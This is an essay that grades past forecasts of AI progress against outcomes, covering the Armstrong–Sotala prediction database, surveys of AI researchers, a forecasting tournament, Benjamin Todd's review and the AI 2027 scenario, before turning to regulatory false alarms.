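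About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at forecasting AI, and that forecasters might be choosing a date near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off to embarrass them. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

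Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each forecast was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the Life journalist, was counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

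Armstrong then redid the analysis with cleaned data and proper groups. The first row covers people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
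| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The clustering is therefore strongest among people who have committed their careers to the idea. It is a reason to distrust the exact dates, because predictions of "20 years" made in 1960 and in 2010 cannot both be right, but it does not show that the later ones were wrong.

All 15 settled forecasts failed, but this does not give a failure rate. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of when it will arrive can only be settled by failing, and forecasts whose dates haven't passed remain open. The database also leaves out anyone who said "never", because it required a date.

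AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset, with 65 forecasts left after removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's forecast, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. The six forecasts from before 1980 all expected a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Apart from this difference, forecasts from before and after 2000 were similar.

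Even these 65 forecasts are far from independent. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviewees were varied and included a Fields medallist and a historian, so counting them as a single case would go too far. But the people who searched for the forecasts moved in the same circles as Kruel and the futurists, and a search by people from another field might have found quite different ones.

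### Dreyfus and other early sceptics

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the optimism of the field's founders with Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of it. The founders expressed their optimism in the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. The workshop's four organisers included Minsky, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and they broke the problem down carefully. Dreyfus had no background in computing and compared AI research to alchemy.

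The organisers seemed more trustworthy by every sign available at the time, but Dreyfus was much closer to the truth. He argued that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language, that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that early success in AI was often followed by disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think he was right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but agreed with Armstrong and colleagues after reading Dreyfus's original paper.

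Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the programs of the 1960s to all digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that the long-term hope lay with non-digital machines. Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" in his paper as shorthand for a computer programmed with the methods of the day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. If so, Dreyfus was largely right, since those methods never produced human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues think the paper does imply a limit on AI, and they give no weight to his later denials. On their reading he was wrong, because today's language models run on digital computers.

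Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Machines now use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve before, so the Dartmouth organisers were badly wrong about the pace of progress but much less wrong about what machines could eventually do.

The comparison doesn't justify trusting outsiders in general. Armstrong and colleagues say that outsiders' predictions are most often wrong, and that AI researchers in 1965 should simply have allowed for the possibility that Dreyfus had a point. Another outsider, the librarian Mortimer Taube, had argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser observes that Taube never explained why the same objection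 would not apply to the human brain.

Some of the best early scepticism came from inside the field. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was warning that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer. In 1963 he predicted "remarkable advances" in rule-of-thumb programming within ten or twenty years, but little from artificial neural networks in that time. He also thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

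### Go, language models and mathematics

The sceptics in the table made their claims in public and in words clear enough to check.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon, 1963 | On neural networks in the next decade or two: "I do not expect too much in the way of spectacular results" | Held |
| A US advisory committee under John Pierce, 1966 | On machine translation of general scientific text: "none is in immediate prospect" | Held |
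| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | Failed after 19 years |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014 | A computer will beat the best players in "maybe" ten years | Failed after two years |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | On a fact of everyday physics: "your GPT-5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this" | Failed by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, March 2024 | By the end of 2024: "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | Held on GPT-5; disputed on the advance |
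| Terence Tao, mathematician, November 2024 | The problems in a new mathematics benchmark will "resist AIs for several years at least" | Failed |

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. This was 81 years earlier than Hut had predicted (a signed error of −81) and 8 years earlier than Coulom had (−8). Coulom wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time and told Wired that he did not like making predictions. Both men hedged with "may" or "maybe", which people who quote them tend to drop. Some optimists were right, including Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, who wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". Hsu was right about the date, but he expected to win by brute-force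 search, and AlphaGo depended heavily on neural networks.

LeCun argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text could not learn that an object resting on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it, because no text explains this. OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly by early 2023. LeCun's wider view, that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, does not depend on this example and is still unresolved.

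Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, as OpenAI released it in August 2025. But in the last months of 2024, OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People disagree about whether these models were a massive advance.

Tao had looked at a sample of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI. About six weeks after the benchmark was announced, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved a quarter of the whole set. AI systems have since moved on to open research problems, including many on djbinder's list.

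The two claims from the 1960s concerned particular methods or the near future, and both held. Hut, who predicted a century, and LeCun, who said "never", made much stronger claims and were wrong. Coulom and Tao made more careful forecasts, of ten years and "several" years, but still underestimated progress over the next two years. A sceptic's short-term prediction seems to have been more likely to hold in the 1960s than recently, though a handful of famous cases is only suggestive evidence.

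### The AI Forecast Ledger

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI" and checks them against dated evidence. Its 15 August 2026 issue listed 12 forecasts. Five had been settled, with one hit and four misses.

The hit is a forecast that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. But when Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared forecasts in 2021, Yudkowsky gave the event a probability of "at least 16%" and Christiano gave it about 8%, so neither expected it to happen. Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, which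 counts in his favour, but both would have failed denials under Mullins's rules.

The four misses differ a good deal from one another.

**Hinton on radiologists.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He said it would take ten years at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The Ledger scores the prediction on employment and reports that the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

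However, Hinton combined a forecast about capability with advice about training. The advice was bad, because the United States is short of radiologists, whose average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and training fewer would have made the shortage worse. In 2025, Hinton said he had meant only that software would read scans better than radiologists do. The number of radiologists doesn't settle that claim, but his clarification came nine years late and doesn't make the advice any better. Even where software reads an image well, Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and an ageing population needs more scans.

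Read as a forecast that radiologists' jobs would disappear, Hinton's remark belongs under "has not happened" rather than "late", since even its ten-year limit ran out in 2026. However, not every shortage in radiology is evidence against the forecast. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) sets the remark beside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area in its headline, but technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

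**Amodei on code.** In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, the forecast clearly failed. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study in which AI had written about 29% of a sample of US code on the software-sharing site GitHub.

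The forecast came much closer to being true at Anthropic. Amodei later spoke as though it had come true there, but Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, judges it probably false in a straightforward sense. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. Under Mullins's 30% tolerance, a six-month forecast has a margin of less than two months, so even 90% in January would have been too late. The forecast was therefore months late for one leading company, which agrees with Benjamin Todd's verdict that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. As Redwood Research points out, the share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done.

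**Musk on intelligence.** In March 2024 Elon Musk posted that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The Ledger scores this as a miss at the end of 2025. It is hard to say whether the forecast is merely late, because Musk named no test. "Smarter" could mean beating everyone at one task, such as Go, or outdoing the best person at every intellectual task with a single system.

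**Altman on agents.** In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. This is the most debatable of the four misses. Mullins would have excluded it because of the word "may", and programmers were already handing much of their work to agents by the end of that year, though the effect on companies' output is doubtful.

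The evidence since then is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a report on Meta's abandoned plan to shrink some teams by 60% and rely on agents. It also lists a Stanford study in which employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 19% relative to other occupations. The study covers AI in general, and agents may account for only part of its effect on jobs.

### Why loud predictions are usually optimistic

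Eleven of the Ledger's 12 entries are forecasts of what AI will achieve. The only sceptical one, LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade off, is still open, so the count cannot show how often sceptics are wrong. Newspapers and computing magazines have more reason to publish predictions of change than of no change, and the company heads who predict change also have products to sell and investors to impress.

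AI Impacts compared people who volunteered forecasts of human-level AI with similar people who answered surveys. The survey dates were later in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same in the rest. The median for AI researchers was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in Kruel's interviews. Overall, the gap was around a decade. The grouping was rough, but the gap is what one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to speak up.

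Early tallies also make optimists look worse, because the forecasts with the earliest deadlines are settled first. Suppose 12 people forecast the same event, with one deadline in each year from 2025 to 2036, and it happens in 2030. At the end of 2026, two forecasts have been settled, both misses. At the end of 2030, all 12 have been settled, with five misses and seven hits. The Ledger's seven open forecasts mostly have later deadlines than its five settled ones, so its success rate could rise a lot without anyone becoming a better forecaster.

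Five predictions, one of them successful, are also too few to establish a success rate. Even if the five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 72%. Resolved forecasts are scarce across the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of the main weaknesses of attempts to predict AGI.

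A less selective list gives a higher figure. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades all of them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partly correct predictions get half credit. The publishers choose and grade their own predictions, so the score may be generous, but they cannot drop the dull ones or the failures afterwards.

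## How AI surveys, forecasting tournaments and scenarios turned out

Surveys and forecasting tournaments give a fairer count of both kinds of error than any collection of quotations. The organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, and everyone who takes part has to answer them. A researcher who thinks AI will need 20 years to write a decent school essay may never say so in public, but a survey records that opinion alongside the enthusiast's. Most surveys ask for the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the event comes sooner, the group was too sceptical, and if it comes later, the group was too optimistic.

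### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject, in case people with strong views were more likely to reply. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. They had fewer citations on average than those who did not respond, but citation counts did not predict how soon someone expected human-level AI.

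The survey listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. For each one, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when it would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared the forecasts with what had happened. The table shows 15 of the milestones that had arrived or were due by one of the two sets of dates.

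| Milestone | Forecast, from the published medians | Forecast, as Alexander gives it | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2022 |
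| Transcribe accented speech | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2022 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
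| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at Atari after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2024 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than forecast and six that came later, and found the researchers' accuracy astonishing. At least seven were late by the dates in his own table, though his conclusion that the forecasts showed no clear bias still holds. It doesn't hold with the published medians, because nine of the ten achieved milestones in the table came early and one came in the year forecast, while only three of those not yet achieved were clearly overdue. The essay forecast, which Alexander praised as exactly right, was three years too late.

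The two sets of dates come from the same survey. Alexander took the median year that respondents gave. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and combined two forms of the question. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, and different choices can give very different dates. The 2016 forecast for beating professional testers at every Atari game is 2025 by the original method, but late 2033 by the method that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used on the same answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

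Checking the forecasts in 2023 also biases the result towards finding that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, because a milestone forecast for 2026 could already have come early but could not yet be late. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the milestones achieved by January 2022 and comparing that count with the 3.92 that the 2016 forecasts implied by then. They found two, poker and Atari. Alexander lists four by the end of 2021, including poker but not Atari. Four is almost exactly what the 2016 forecasts implied, and two is within the margin of error.

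Six more milestones arrived in 2022, five of them with the release of ChatGPT. So the 2016 researchers' forecasts were about right, or slightly too optimistic, for five years, and then too pessimistic. Some of the apparent failures of optimism may not be failures, because the survey asked when milestones would be feasible. A leading laboratory might have been able to beat the best Angry Birds players years ago if it had cared enough to try.

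### How later surveys moved

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 with stricter wording, which required a milestone to be achieved and made public. Even so, the forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved about 25 years earlier, and the one for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Respondents predicted 2024 for the Atari milestone, but Zhang and colleagues judged that DeepMind reached it within six months.

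The 2022 survey did much worse. It closed three months before ChatGPT came out, and respondents expected the five milestones that ChatGPT met to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as winning at poker, which they put in 2027 although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. Alexander, writing in 2023, found nine milestones that had come sooner than forecast and none that had come later, but none could have been late yet because the earliest forecast date was 2024. The early arrivals are stronger evidence of error, because eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' own 90% ranges.

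Alexander suggests that people answer with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved about three years later, half the six-year shift this theory would predict if nobody learned anything. Someone who forecasts this way can look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next.

Forecasts of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, barely changed until 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about four times as many as the year before.

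| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each date is the year by which researchers collectively gave the event a 50% chance of happening. The two columns describe nearly the same event, but their dates for 2023 are about 70 years apart, so whether AI researchers count as optimists or sceptics depends partly on the wording. It also depends on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI expected it in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34.

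The 13-year shift in the HLMI date was also much larger than the average change of one year across the 32 repeated milestones, of which 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey and found that the group's HLMI date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could be chance.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In another survey in the series, in December 2024, researchers expected this to happen in about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the forecasts had signed errors of −24 and −28 years.

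### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on mostly geopolitical questions, and 89 experts on threats to humanity. Participants in this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. They made their last forecasts in October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

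The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four concern tests of AI ability. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
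| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave the olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, close to the 8% that Christiano had given a year earlier. If the four results were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the results are closely related. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the four have an effective sample size of only 1.6 independent cases.

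The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Climate experts were further off, with forecasts of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. Neither a general distrust of new technology nor a general enthusiasm for it would explain the superforecasters' errors in both fields.

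Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individually, superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, but it would have done very badly on the AI questions.

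### A survey of enthusiasts

A group that expected fast progress predicted AI test results more accurately than the superforecasters or the academic researchers. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

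| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
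| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench, too cautious about Cybench and revenue, and expected far more public concern than there was. Their FrontierMath forecast was good partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% had already passed the median of the forecasts entered before the announcement. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

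These respondents were volunteers, so their record can't be generalized to all AI professionals. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts and other people's. Many of the comparisons use questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions.

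| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
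| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers about 2054; Todd 7% by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most people expected none | None |

(The third question uses a measure from the research organisation METR, which rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person.)

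Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The size of the error varied widely between questions. The revenue forecast was about five months too late, the task-length forecast about eight months, Todd's forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030 more than three years, and the researchers' maths forecast 28 years. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

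Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds the same number of points each year will soon be too low.

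Company leaders were the main group that Todd found too optimistic. When they forecast that something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess. The errors were small in months, but the longest waits were three times the forecast, so many such forecasts would fail Mullins's 30% rule. Leaders see models before release, which probably keeps them from underestimating progress as much as everyone else. But they also have products to sell, and they often talk about what people will do with AI, which takes longer than building it.

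Todd's verdict depends partly on which questions he could score. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, because test scores do not go back down, but it could not yet have proved too high. Todd suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too high, but that question was still open. The list also consists largely of questions about mathematics, programming and revenue, where growth was fastest. A list about household robots or the labour market might have come out differently, and those who expected little change did better on the one question about GDP and employment.

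These objections do more to weaken the claim that *almost everyone* underestimated AI than to weaken the individual results. When a score passes a forecast a year early, that result doesn't depend on when Todd checked.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. It is one of the boldest detailed forecasts, and people can check many of its numbers.

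In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by comparing the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. A value of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that valuation in October, so its pace was about a third of the predicted one.

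Taken together, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. This was failed optimism about speed, at a time when most other forecasters were too pessimistic.

Individual measures varied widely:

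- **Software problems.** The scenario had SWE-bench scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, when the scenario had the largest company at $38 billion.
- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.
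- **Speed-up of AI research.** AI was helping researchers less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it helped at the start.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second method worse, although it makes their forecast look more accurate. Mullins's 30% rule would require a pace of at least 77%, so the scenario fails at 65%, narrowly fails at 75% and passes at 84%.

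Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on pace. For example, it predicted that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and descriptions like these are easier to grade generously than numbers. But they published the full list of numerical predictions, so other people can check the scores.

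The scenario's main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, is still open. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario showed the course of events its creators thought most likely, but their median dates were later.

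In December 2024, the researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a famous maths problem. It took less than two, so by the same measure of pace, progress was roughly 17 times as fast as they had forecast. This was the question they did worst on, while AI 2027's figure is an average, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But on this question, the enthusiasts were a far better guide than the researchers.

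### Why tallies of loud predictions look different

In the surveys and tournaments, recent forecasts that were wrong about what AI can do were mostly too sceptical. AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression, since one of its five settled predictions came true. Both can be accurate because they sample different people.

Suppose that 100 researchers each predict the year of some achievement. Five of them say 2026 and make the news, while the median answer is 2040. The achievement comes in 2028. From the same set of answers, someone tallying news stories will count five optimists who were wrong, while someone using the survey will find a median that was 12 years too late.

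Most of the Ledger's misses also concern a different subject, AI at work, which depends on what employers do. The surveys and tournaments mainly covered tasks and test scores. The Ledger's one success, the olympiad gold medal, is a test score, and the tournament's forecasters made their worst error on it.

Surveys are also subject to selection bias. Sarma and colleagues warn that they may attract researchers who are hopeful about their field. If so, the median researcher expected even slower progress than the surveys indicate.

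### A short record of a single boom

Nearly all of the surprises in these counts date from 2022 to 2026, when large language models improved very quickly. Someone checking the 2016 survey at the start of 2022 would have found no sign that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. The questions also overlap heavily. ChatGPT met five milestones at once, and FrontierMath, the olympiad and the open problems all require similar mathematical skill. Dozens of failed forecasts may therefore reflect one shared mistake, the assumption that progress would continue at its earlier rate. Forecasters could make the opposite error if they now assume the recent rate will continue and progress slows.

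Success on short-term questions may not carry over to the long-term ones that people argue about most. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how much worse they do on other kinds, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election.

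Test scores are also an uncertain guide to economic effects. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code, so a high score does not show that AI can do a researcher's job. Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful, and even enthusiasts underestimated it. But revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more the economy produces. Forecasters were right to expect little visible effect on GDP and employment by 2026, even though many badly underestimated how capable the models would be.

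Forecasts of wider effects are harder to score, and sometimes harder to report accurately. *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. One reader objected that this misreports what the experts answered. A grader in 2030 will also have to decide how to score the forecast if AI has achieved only some of these things.

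## How warnings of harm turned out

Warnings and reassurances are harder to score than forecasts of what a machine will be able to do. A grader has to find out whether the harm occurred and whether the technology caused it, and people often act on a warning before anyone can tell if it was right. Wise found that forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. This suggests that warnings and reassurances both fail often, but not which fail more often. The few people who have tried to count these failures mostly studied health and the environment, where governments have been responding to warnings for decades.

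### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of hazards, such as asbestos, that governments had neglected despite early warnings. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which government precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from four publications. Hansen and Tickner later described the work in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume of case studies.

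A case had to meet two conditions to count as a "regulatory false positive". First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

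| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The authorities took no action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
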